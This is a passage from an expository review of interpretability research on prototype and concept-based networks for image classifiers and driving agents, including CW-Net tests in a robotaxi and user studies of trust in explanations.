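Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) were the first to question ProtoPNet's interpretability on these grounds, in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argue that the bird classifier's explanations make sense only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. This requirement is strict, since people could in principle learn to interpret an unfamiliar kind of similarity. But they would need to know what it consisted of, and they can't tell that from the encoder's numbers.

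In one experiment, the researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and left the others alone. The compression leaves faint traces that people barely notice. The researchers then trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different vision network, on the mixture. The networks were right 80% to 82% of the time on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the uncompressed originals.

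The whole loss must come from the species with compressed training pictures, because the test photographs of the other species were identical in both tests. If the networks did equally well on both halves of the species at first, their accuracy on the affected half fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18%. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression traces as a clue to the species.

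The explanations did not reveal this. For a compressed photograph, they showed parts of the bird next to similar-looking parts of other birds. When Hoffmann and colleagues used the uncompressed version, the similarity scores dropped sharply and other prototypes often scored highest, although a person could hardly tell the two photographs apart.

They largely fixed the problem by compressing a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species. The scores still varied, but less, and accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76% to 78%, close to that of ordinary ProtoPNets. However, someone would have to suspect compression before trying this fix, and nothing in the explanations suggests that compression is the cause.

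### Recognising birds by car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much the content of the prototypes matters. They used ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet whose encoder is a vision transformer. Each prototype consists of up to four small patches. The network compares each patch with part of the photograph using cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the two vectors but not their magnitudes. Each comparison adds at most 1, so a prototype's highest possible score is 4.

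They first trained the network to recognise 200 bird species in the usual way. Then they replaced its prototypes with the most similar parts they could find in photographs of cars, and adjusted the last layer's weights to suit them. They also tried replacements from 13 bird species outside the 200. The table shows how often each version named the right bird.

| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
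|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT encoder, replacing every bird prototype with a car part lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Car parts worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds, so whether the prototypes showed birds made no measurable difference. Accuracy fell considerably more with DeiT-Tiny, the smallest encoder.

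The resulting explanations absurdly match parts of birds to parts of cars. The DeiT-Small version identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. It matched the blue parts of a lazuli bunting with blue parts of cars, and another prototype linked black wings with black car doors. The network may be going by colour, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that this, too, is a person's guess about what it has learned.

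#### Why adjusting the last layer is enough

The last layer receives only similarity scores, not the pictures, and scores for the wrong objects can contain the same information as scores for the right ones.

Suppose the encoder describes a patch with two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, scaled so that the vector $(x_1, x_2)$ has length 1. Species A has the prototype (1, 0) and species B has (0, 1), so the patch's cosine similarities to them are $x_1$ and $x_2$. With weights of 1 and −1, the network chooses species A whenever $x_1 - x_2$ is positive.

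Now replace the prototypes with two car parts at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A patch typical of species A, at (1, 0), scores 0.8 and 0.6, so it resembles both car parts fairly well. But the difference between the scores still contains everything the network needs:

$$x_1 - x_2 = 5\,\big[(0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2) - (0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)\big]$$

With weights of 5 and −5, the last layer reproduces the original decision exactly. The real network, which has 2,000 prototypes and keeps only the best match for each, reproduces it approximately. The prototypes act as reference points, just as a navigator can fix a ship's position from either church towers or factory chimneys.

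The reference points can't be completely arbitrary. When Baniecki and Biecek assigned car photographs to bird species at random and used them for the ordinary projection step, accuracy was only 69% to 77%. Accuracy was higher when they chose the car parts closest to the original prototypes.

#### What the car parts say about ordinary prototypes

The statement "this bird's eye is close to this headlight" is true in latent space, and that closeness did contribute to the network's answer. But it isn't a reason that a person could check or use to predict the network's next answer. The same may be true when the prototype shows another bird's eye, but nobody would notice because the match looks reasonable.

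It is fair to reply, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did about attention weights, that the altered network is a different network. The original network's bird prototypes may well match for sensible reasons, even if car parts could do the same job. Someone still has to show that the reasons are sensible, and high accuracy can't show it, because the network with car prototypes is nearly as accurate.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". This goes somewhat further than their experiment supports, since people can still follow how the network gets from its similarity scores to its answer. They also showed that someone can deliberately make a network display plausible prototypes for a decision based on something else.

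### Attempts to close the gap

#### Networks without stored examples

PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues' answer to the sun-and-dog problem, has no projection step. Its encoder divides a photograph into a grid of patches, and a softmax spreads each patch's weight of 1 over several hundred or more prototypes. Before it learns any species, the network trains on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. The alterations are ones that a person would consider unimportant. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the softmax weights for the same patch in the two copies, training reduces

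$$-\log(z' \cdot z'')$$

This term is zero when both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. If one copy does so and the other splits the patch evenly between two prototypes, the term is 0.69. A second term pushes the network to use all its prototypes, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same one.

To check the result, Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and measured how often they contained the same part of the bird. The average was 0.93 for PIP-Net and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. But PIP-Net used a newer encoder. With the same type of encoder as ProtoPNet, it reached only 0.65, so more than half of the improvement seems to come from the encoder rather than the new training method.

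Baniecki and Biecek accept that nobody can swap PIP-Net's prototypes for car parts in the same way, because PIP-Net has no stored examples to replace. For the same reason, it does not compare a new picture with past cases, and the patches it displays only illustrate what activates each prototype. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes with no clear meaning.

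#### Corrections by people

ProtoPDebug, the method in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), has people look at each prototype alongside photographs it matches strongly and mark it if it responds to something irrelevant, such as the background. Further training then steers the network away from the marked patterns. Marking a prototype takes much less work than outlining the relevant pixels in every photograph.

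*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) automates most of this work. Online workers rated heatmaps from 1 to 5, and 500 of these ratings were enough to train a second network to predict, with 90% accuracy, which of two heatmaps people would prefer. The paper's framework, R3, uses these predictions to move mediocre prototypes towards better patches and replace the worst ones, and then retrains the classifier.

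With ResNet-34, one of the encoders, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 58.1% after the prototypes changed and rose to 80.2% after retraining. On average across six versions of ProtoPNet, the share of the strongest activation located on the bird rose from 73% to 87%.

R3 probably removes many prototypes that respond to branches or sky. But the workers scored a heatmap mainly by how much of it covered the bird, with a small adjustment for how characteristic the body part was, so a prototype that responded to compression traces on a bird's head would get a top score. The recovery in accuracy is also weak evidence that the new prototypes are better reasons, because retraining restored most of the accuracy with car parts too. Li and colleagues point out that ratings may penalise features that help the network but confuse people, such as texture and contrast.

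#### More examples, or examples that look more alike

Showing several matches for each prototype lets a viewer check what the matches have in common. With ten matches, a viewer would quickly notice if a prototype responds to both suns and dogs. For the submarine game Seaquest, *ProtoX* overlays the 60 frames closest to a prototype for firing. The submarine's position varies, but the enemies are always to its right, so the enemies' position is more likely to matter than the submarine's. This method can't reveal features that people don't see, such as image compression, or separate two features that always occur together.

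A more recent design, the *Engram Memory Network* (2026), picks examples to suit each input. On two automatic measures of visual similarity, its examples were on average 17% closer to the input than those of the best competing method. This makes the explanations more plausible but doesn't show that the resemblance caused the decision. In a more informative test, the researchers trained the network only on broad categories, such as "tree", then checked whether it matched pines with pines and oaks with oaks. It did so substantially better than its competitors, which suggests that its latent space reflects some finer distinctions that people also make.

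### Which objections apply to agents

All of these experiments except the one in *ProtoX* tested classifiers of still photographs. Kenny and colleagues designed PW-Net for agents. It uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula and an equally opaque encoder, but it compares whole scenes instead of patches and has far fewer prototypes.

PW-Net has the same gap between latent and visual similarity as ProtoPNet, and comparing whole scenes probably makes it worse. ProtoPNet marks a region, so a viewer can notice if a match rests on the background, but PW-Net marks none. Comparing whole scenes does avoid the problem that a highlighted patch may not contain whatever produced the match.

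Compression traces are unlikely in a video game, where the same program draws every frame, but a car's camera can introduce artefacts. Games often contain other misleading clues, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. Like compression traces, these clues predict the right answer during training, and the explanation doesn't reveal their role.

The car-parts result applies only partly to PW-Net. A person fixes the weights of PW-Net's last layer, so training can't adjust them to compensate for unsuitable prototypes. But training does adjust the maps that come before the comparison, after someone has chosen the prototypes. Training could produce a map that discards everything that distinguishes an unsuitable example from a right turn. This must have limits, since PW-Net drove very badly in Vamshi and Yang's test with prototypes from K-means clustering.

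Having few prototypes also helps, because a PW-Net with four prototypes can display every score that goes into an action. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that prototype explanations need formal guarantees, using a classifier for two penguin species as an example. One of the classifier's prototypes can appear in both species, so finding it in a picture is not enough to identify the species.

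The repairs are less useful for agents. People already choose PW-Net's prototypes, so they don't need to remove meaningless ones, but choosing a clear picture of a right turn doesn't ensure that the network compares other scenes with it sensibly. Training with altered copies, as PIP-Net does, would require changing the encoder, which PW-Net deliberately leaves unchanged.

### A test for a driving agent

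A direct test would change one thing in the scene at a time and measure the effect on the similarity score. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does something similar for classifiers, measuring how much different visual characteristics contribute to a match.

Suppose a PW-Net in Car Racing steers right and its explanation shows a high similarity to the example of a right turn. A viewer would assume that the score is high because the road bends in both scenes. To test this, an experimenter could edit several hundred such scenes through the game's program, so that they remain realistic, and recompute the scores with the prototypes and maps unchanged. If the score is 2.40 in the original scene, 2.30 with differently coloured grass and 0.41 with a straight road, the grass colour accounts for 0.10 and the bend for 1.99.

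This would separate a network that compares roads from one that compares scenery. It would not rule out maps that only repeat the old agent's action, because straightening the road also changes what the old agent would do. To rule those out, the experimenter needs a scene where the old agent steers the same way for a different reason. For example, the car could be on a straight road but too far to the left, placed so that the old agent steers right exactly as hard as it did in the bend.

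The table shows what should happen to the right-turn score in each case if the old agent's steering does not depend on the colour of the grass.

| Change to the scene | If the maps compare the road | If the maps repeat the old action | If the maps compare scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grass colour, same bend | No change | No change | Large change |
| Straight road, same scenery | Large fall | Large fall | No change |
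| Straight road, car too far left, same steering | Large fall | No change | No change |

The old agent's steering may well depend on the grass. Vamshi and Yang's driving agent learned with PPO, and an ordinary PPO agent did much worse when Tang and colleagues recoloured the road and grass in this game. The experimenter should therefore record the old agent's steering in every edited scene. If the grass changes both the steering and the score, the explanation faithfully reflects the agent's mistaken reliance on grass, but a viewer who sees two bends side by side will still misread it.

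The same method could be used to look for dangerous omissions. Vamshi and Yang's agent failed in a modified version of the game with new types of road and red obstacles. If an obstacle in the middle of a right-hand bend barely lowers the right-turn score, the network treats the blocked road as almost the same as the clear road in the example. Someone who ran this test before the agent drove would learn that it is likely to hit the obstacle. They could not learn this from the picture of the prototype or the score for an ordinary bend.

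## From prototypes to named concepts in a real self-driving car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) uses labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" where PW-Net uses example scenes. A label names a feature, whereas a viewer shown a picture of a right-hand bend can't tell which of its features made the agent treat the present scene as similar. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, built CW-Net by scaling up PW-Net and tested it in a real self-driving car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A later version, with different online studies, appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

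### Concept layers in classifiers and agents

CW-Net is a kind of concept bottleneck model. Such a model predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then computes its answer from those predictions. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write the two steps as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat{c}$ the predicted concepts and $\hat{y}$ the answer. A bird classifier, for instance, might predict 112 visible traits and use them to choose one of 200 species. If it gets a trait wrong, a person can correct that value and let $f$ compute the species again. Nobody can correct a prototype network in this way, because nobody knows what the right similarity score would be.

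Several teams have put concept layers into agents. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares two versions. In the "hard" version, the last layer of the policy receives only the concepts. In the "soft" version, it also receives a residual, a list of numbers that can carry information the concepts leave out. The soft version doesn't need a complete set of concepts, but its action may depend little on the concepts it displays. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a concept layer to predict control commands for driving from sequences of scenes.

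Overriding an agent's concepts can test whether they cause its actions. *Prism* (2026) does this with game-playing agents, replacing the concept in each of 500 states with five alternatives and counting how often the action changes. In another test, the agent made random legal moves whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of states, this cut the agent's win rate against the Go program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. For 60 of the other concepts, the drop was under 5%. The second test measures how much the moves in those states matter, but not what the concept stands for.

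### A planner that receives objects instead of pixels

A self-driving car's planner decides where the car goes next. The planner used for CW-Net is a modified version of DriveIRL. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of DriveIRL in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip.

A separate perception system turns the sensor data into a symbolic scene, which the planner receives instead of pixels. Every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene is a box with a type, a direction and a speed. A map adds lanes, crossings, traffic lights and speed limits. CW-Net is therefore a vision-based agent only in a loose sense. Image compression and the colour of the grass can't cause errors in its encoder, but the encoder also has no information about anything missing from the symbolic scene.

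DriveIRL chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A hand-written generator proposes candidate trajectories, usually 50 to 150 of them. Each is a sequence of future positions, headings and speeds, and they range from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A safety filter removes unsafe candidates. It assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes hard and that the car follows the candidate for one second before braking too. If the gap would fall below 1.5 metres, the candidate is out.
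3. A neural network gives each remaining trajectory a score, called its reward, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The network learned its scores from about 556 hours of driving by a skilled human. A softmax turns the candidates' rewards into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the trajectory the human took.

### Inserting the concept layer

The planner that Kenny and colleagues started from has a scene encoder, a set of candidate trajectories and a reward layer that scores them. CW-Net puts a concept layer after the encoder and replaces the reward layer with a new one that receives only the concepts. For a scene $s$ and a candidate $\tau$, the computation is

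$$z_\tau = f_{enc}(s, \tau), \qquad c_\tau = g(z_\tau), \qquad r(\tau) = h(c_\tau)$$

where $g$ is the concept layer, $h$ the new reward layer, $c_\tau$ the list of concept activations and $r(\tau)$ the candidate's reward.

The activations must differ between candidate trajectories. If they described only the scene, every trajectory would get the same reward and the car would have no basis for choosing. The activation for "Approaching stopped vehicle" must therefore depend on both the scene and the trajectory. It might be high for a trajectory that continues towards a parked lorry and low for one that stops well short.

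The rest of the planner stays frozen during training. The concept layer learns from labelled scenes, and the new reward layer learns to reproduce the original planner's choices. Like PW-Net, CW-Net therefore inherits the original agent's mistakes. The *Nature* version was trained on 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

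People could hardly label that many scenes by hand, but simple rules can label them automatically. Phan-Minh and colleagues, for example, tagged a recording as "approaching stopped vehicle" if the car was moving towards a stationary vehicle ahead and came within 10 metres of it. The tag applied to 8.4% of their recordings.

Kenny and colleagues also built a parallel variant, whose concept labels may correctly describe what the encoder represents but do not affect the choice of trajectory. By the definition used for PW-Net, this variant gives a post-hoc explanation, while the main version is interpretable by design.

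### Driving performance and the accuracy of the labels

In the preprint's simulations, adding the concept layer changed the driving metrics by less than 1%. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the work, also reports a change of less than 1%. But average metrics are a poor guide to rare events. DriveIRL collided in about one in a thousand test scenarios, so doubling its collisions would have raised that rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

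The labels were much less reliable than the driving. The preprint reports an accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. Precision is the share of active labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases in which the label is active. If all three figures describe the same set of yes-or-no judgements, 1,000 of them would divide up as follows:

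| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label active | 126 | 422 |
| Label inactive | 38 | 414 |

The figures combine several concepts, so the counts for any one label will differ. Overall, a system that never activated a label would be right 84% of the time, because the concept is present in about 16% of cases. When the label is active, the concept is present in 23% of cases, so an active label is weak evidence about the road. An inactive label is somewhat more informative, since it halves the chance that the concept is present, from 16% to about 8%.

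### Wrong about the road, faithful to the planner

An inaccurate label can still be a faithful explanation, because faithfulness depends on what caused the decision. Suppose the road is empty and the planner compares two trajectories, continuing and braking. The reward layer multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −4 and "driving slowly" by −2, then adds the results.

| | Approaching stopped vehicle | Driving slowly | Reward |
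|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.8 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 |

Braking has the higher reward, so the car brakes. If the first activation had been 0.1 for both trajectories, continuing would have scored −0.6 and braking −2.0, and the car would have driven on. There is no stopped vehicle, but the high activation did make the car brake. A more accurate label from a separate system would indicate an empty road, but it would not explain why the car braked.

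This works only if the activation means what its name suggests. Parisini and colleagues study a failure called leakage, in which a concept's activation also carries information that the name doesn't cover. In one of their examples, a network learns two yes-or-no concepts and predicts whether at least one is true. When training puts little emphasis on the concepts, the first concept's activation resembles the final answer more than the concept itself.

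*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ its learned activation and $Y$ the correct answer. In CW-Net's case, leakage would mean that the "approaching stopped vehicle" activation reveals more about which trajectory to choose than the presence of a stopped vehicle does.

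Parisini and colleagues found that leakage increases when models use graded activations for yes-or-no concepts and when the concepts omit something the task requires. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 groups of models they compared. They also discuss networks that represent each concept with a list of numbers. On the bird dataset, these networks kept essentially the same accuracy after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so the remaining concepts must have contained much more information than their names suggest.

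They did not test CW-Net, but its own results suggest leakage. Its reward layer chooses among dozens of trajectories almost as well as the original planner, which would be hard if it received only the meaning of such unreliable labels. The activations probably also carry details such as the distance to the car ahead. To check, one could round every activation to 0 or 1 and rerun the simulations. If the driving got much worse, the reward layer would be relying on fine differences between activations that the labels don't describe.

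### Three cases on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. They describe three cases in which CW-Net's explanations helped the driver understand the car.

#### Parked vehicles

The first case, which involved parked vehicles, provides the least evidence that CW-Net's explanations are faithful, because the car was running the parallel variant. In that variant, the original reward layer chose the trajectory, and the displayed concepts had no effect on it. The concepts may still have helped the driver predict the car's behaviour, since they could correlate with its decisions without causing them.

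#### The traffic cone

In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

The test refutes the driver's explanation. It is weaker evidence for Tomov's conclusion that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, since something else at that spot could also have made the car stop. A more direct test would lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" activation and check whether the planner still stops the car. CW-Net's design makes this easy because the new reward layer receives only the activations.

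Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case for a related reason. A label was active while the car braked, but the trajectory generator had caused the braking. The concept layer can explain only why the planner preferred one candidate trajectory to another. If every candidate involves braking, the car will brake whatever the activations are.

#### The cyclist

In the third case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the activation of "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious.

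The caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive data about cyclists, as The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains. The planner was choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system was overriding them. (MIT News blurs this point by describing the planning model as not properly configured to "detect" the cyclist.)

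The low activation was faithful, since cyclists did not influence the planner's choice. But the display alone could not establish this, because the labels have a recall of 77% and the low activation could have been an ordinary error. The display gave the driver reason to be suspicious, but the researchers needed further analysis to find the cause.

Engineers have another way to find such problems. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a Motional program that sits between a planner and the car and turns the planner's rough trajectory into a safe one. In simulation with a planner called Urban Driver, there were 0.057 collisions per scenario when the program only followed the planner's trajectory, and 0.010 when it also kept the car behind other road users. The planner was equally unsafe in both tests, but the second made it look much safer.

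Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the planner's trajectory with the final one to reveal unsafe behaviour that the program has hidden. In the cyclist case, this comparison could have exposed the danger without a concept layer. But a driver can see the concept display during the drive, and it also suggests what the planner has missed.

### The online studies

The preprint also reports an online study that measured how strongly 120 people agreed with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The explanations therefore did more than confirm what people already thought, whereas heatmaps often only confirm it.

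The *Nature* version reports other studies, and The Rundown gives their sizes. One had 39 participants, nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed answers from 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared CW-Net's explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. In both studies, people predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, and in the larger one they also predicted surprising events better.

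The comparison with speed and steering makes the larger study more convincing, because it shows that the benefit did not come merely from having something extra to look at. But a person was driving the car in the study's recordings from public roads, so the planner's concepts can't have caused the car's movements there. The study therefore provides better evidence about whether the labels help people predict than about whether they are faithful.

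These results don't show how people respond when an active label points to the wrong cause, as it did in the case that Kenny and colleagues dropped. They also don't show that CW-Net prevents crashes. A participant at home can give the display full attention, whereas a safety driver has to watch the road.

### What labels add and what they lose

Labels make the explanation more specific. In the cone case, PW-Net could have shown an earlier scene in which the car stopped behind another vehicle, but the viewer would have had to work out whether the scenes were similar because of the vehicle, the lane or the speed. The label "approaching stopped vehicle" identifies the similarity, if the activation really corresponds to that concept.

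Labels also make some errors measurable. When "close to cyclist" is active, an engineer can check whether a cyclist is nearby. CW-Net's precision in the preprint is only 23%, meaning that 23% of its active labels pass this kind of check. PW-Net's similarity scores may be just as misleading, but their errors can't be measured this way because a similarity score has no comparable right answer.

However, someone has to choose the named concepts in advance and obtain labels for them. Anything outside this set can influence the planner only through concepts with other names. An example scene also shows things nobody thought to name, so a viewer who sees a cone in it might suspect that the cone matters, even if there is no concept for cones.

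A label is also easier to mistake for a fact about the road than a prototype image is. A picture of last week's right turn is clearly not the road ahead, but a passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" may well look for one. In the preprint's tests, fewer than one in four active labels was correct. A display could reduce the confusion by showing the perception system's detections alongside the concepts behind the planner's choice. The driver would then have seen an active label but no detected vehicle in the cone case, and a detected cyclist but an inactive label in the cyclist case.

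The evidence so far comes from one type of planner and a few scenarios. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", and those gaps made it useful for showing that explanations can reveal faults. A better planner would have fewer faults, so a driver might watch the display for hours without learning anything useful.

The display also takes up the driver's attention. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that the developers warn that a production version must not distract people. DriveIRL counts a car as close to the vehicle ahead when the gap is less than 1.7 seconds. A driver who spends that long reading probabilities has no time left to brake, so CW-Net is probably more useful for learning about a planner's faults before an emergency than for dealing with one.

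## Whether people trust these explanations when they should

An explanation such as CW-Net's should make a driver more cautious when the car is about to make a mistake and less anxious when it isn't. This requires people's trust to follow the agent's reliability from one situation to the next. Many studies don't check this, because they measure only how much people say they trust the agent. The studies that do check reach different conclusions, probably in large part because their tasks differ.

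### Stated trust, reliance, prediction and error detection

Studies of trust measure at least four things. Stated trust is how much people say they trust an agent. Reliance is what they do, such as leaving the agent in control or taking over. Prediction is how well they can say what the agent will do next, and error detection is how well they can tell when it is making a mistake.

People can rely more on a model without saying that they trust it more. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested ways of adjusting the probabilities that a classifier reports. One adjustment allowed for people's tendency to misjudge probabilities. It made their decisions follow the classifier's predictions more closely, but the trust they reported was no different.

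Stated trust is the easiest of the four to measure. For *CausalXRL* (2026), participants studied diagrams of what had caused agents' actions in a game, then rated their agreement with several statements. The average rating was 4.75 for the explanations being consistent with the agents' strategies and 4.00 for feeling able to anticipate the agents' next moves. The researchers take these ratings as a sign of strong trust, but people can feel able to anticipate a move and still get it wrong. The study may also have had only eight participants, since all six published averages are multiples of one eighth, apart from rounding.

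Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is, but some studies use the term for stated trust. *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both describe a "trust calibration task" in which people see pairs of gameplay clips and rate, on a five-point scale, how much they trust an original agent and a readable substitute for it. To measure calibration, the researchers would have to compare these ratings with how often each agent makes mistakes.

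*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial with 70 people that treats error detection and trust as separate questions. The researchers expected the 37 people who received explanations to be better than the other 33 at recognising why an agent had failed, and to trust the agent more. Greater trust would not always be a good outcome, since an explanation that reveals a serious fault should lower trust.

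### A numerical example of over-trust

Suppose a driving agent would handle 80 of 100 scenes safely and fail in the other 20. Before each scene, a person decides whether to leave the agent in control or take over. The table shows how often the person might leave it in control.

| | In the 80 safe scenes | In the 20 unsafe scenes | In all 100 scenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 64 | 16 | 80 |
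| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Informative explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 |

With the persuasive explanation, the person relies on the agent in 95% of scenes, although the agent is safe in only 80%. This over-trust leads to three more failures than having no explanation. Counting correct decisions would hide the problem, because the person decides correctly 77 times with the persuasive explanation and 68 times without one. The count is higher because the agent is safe in most scenes, so trusting it is usually right.

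Overall reliance can also be misleading. Without an explanation, the person relies on the agent in 80% of scenes, which matches its reliability, but does so at the same rate in safe and unsafe scenes. The informative explanation cuts the failures from 16 to 4 but leaves the total at 80, so a questionnaire about overall trust might show no change.

This makes some negative results hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people's trust in a language model planner did not differ significantly whether or not it explained its plans. The researchers suggest that people may care mainly about whether the plans are correct, and that the explanations may have helped people adjust their trust by revealing the planner's limitations. An average trust rating can't distinguish between these possibilities.

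*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) calls it practically unattainable to verify that people's trust matches a model's trustworthiness, and tests only whether people trust good models more than bad ones. Verification should be easier for agents in games and simulators, because a researcher can run the agent through a scene and see whether it fails. *xSRL* (2024) describes such a design, in which people see explanations of safe and unsafe agents in risky situations and judge whether each agent will reach its goal safely.

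### Prototypes and unfamiliar roads

The most encouraging results for prototypes come from PW-Net. In a 2023 user study, Kenny and colleagues found that it supported better trust calibration and task performance than standard explanations or a black-box agent. The comparison with other explanations is important because any explanation might help people simply by making them think harder.

Vamshi and Yang ran a study in 2026 with their automatically chosen prototypes for Car Racing. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, and another 25 saw only a short text. Both groups rated the same 20 scenes on a five-point scale for whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the normal game, where the agent drove safely. The other ten came from the modified version with new roads and red obstacles, where the agent failed.

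The two groups rated the normal scenes similarly. In the modified scenes, people without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while those with prototypes rated it more accurately. The prototypes reduced reliance in the unsafe scenes without reducing it much in the safe ones.

Vamshi and Yang report no significance test for the difference in trust between the groups. The text for the group without prototypes also said that the car had learned "from millions of simulations", which may have made the car seem more reliable. Part of the difference could therefore come from this text raising trust rather than from the prototypes lowering it.

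The choice of scenes also made the task easier than it would be on a real road. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so people could do well just by noticing which scenes looked unlike the prototypes. Random frames from the game might have helped as much as the prototypes. A harder test would include unfamiliar scenes that the agent handles well and familiar ones in which it fails. To judge those correctly, people would need to know something about how the agent makes decisions.

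### Displays in automated cars

Excessive trust in a car's automation can impair the driver's response in an emergency, according to *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026). The paper cites earlier research in which drivers who trusted the automation more tended to watch the road less.

Displays can raise trust without necessarily making it more accurate. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. In one, showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental workload. In another, marking objects in the scene made people more aware of the situation but did not change their trust.

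Whether the increase in trust was desirable depends on how much people trusted the car before and how well it drove. If they already trusted it too much, showing them the planned path increased that excess trust. The improvement in CW-Net's online studies is more useful evidence because it was in how well people predicted the car's behaviour.

### Saliency maps and predicting an agent's moves

An early study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), tested whether people understood saliency maps that highlighted whole objects in Pac-Man. In one task, people watched a clip and judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, compared with about 50% for guessing. They evidently learned something about the maps, but they could have matched maps to clips without knowing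 why the agent moved as it did.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) set a harder task in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their two-hour laboratory sessions involved 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects and had to attack one of them. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted its target, then saw which object it attacked and, depending on their group, an explanation.

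One group saw saliency maps, which the researchers made by altering objects, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy. Another saw bars showing how many points of each kind the agent expected from each possible attack. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

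People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, seeing the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the evidence for the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The bars also helped people find a fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for harming friendly objects even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

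Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group's accuracy improved over the session, and the best group varied from one decision to the next. In the fourth decision, 77% of people were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or threatened a friend. In three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Many people with both explanations seem to have had too much to consider. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

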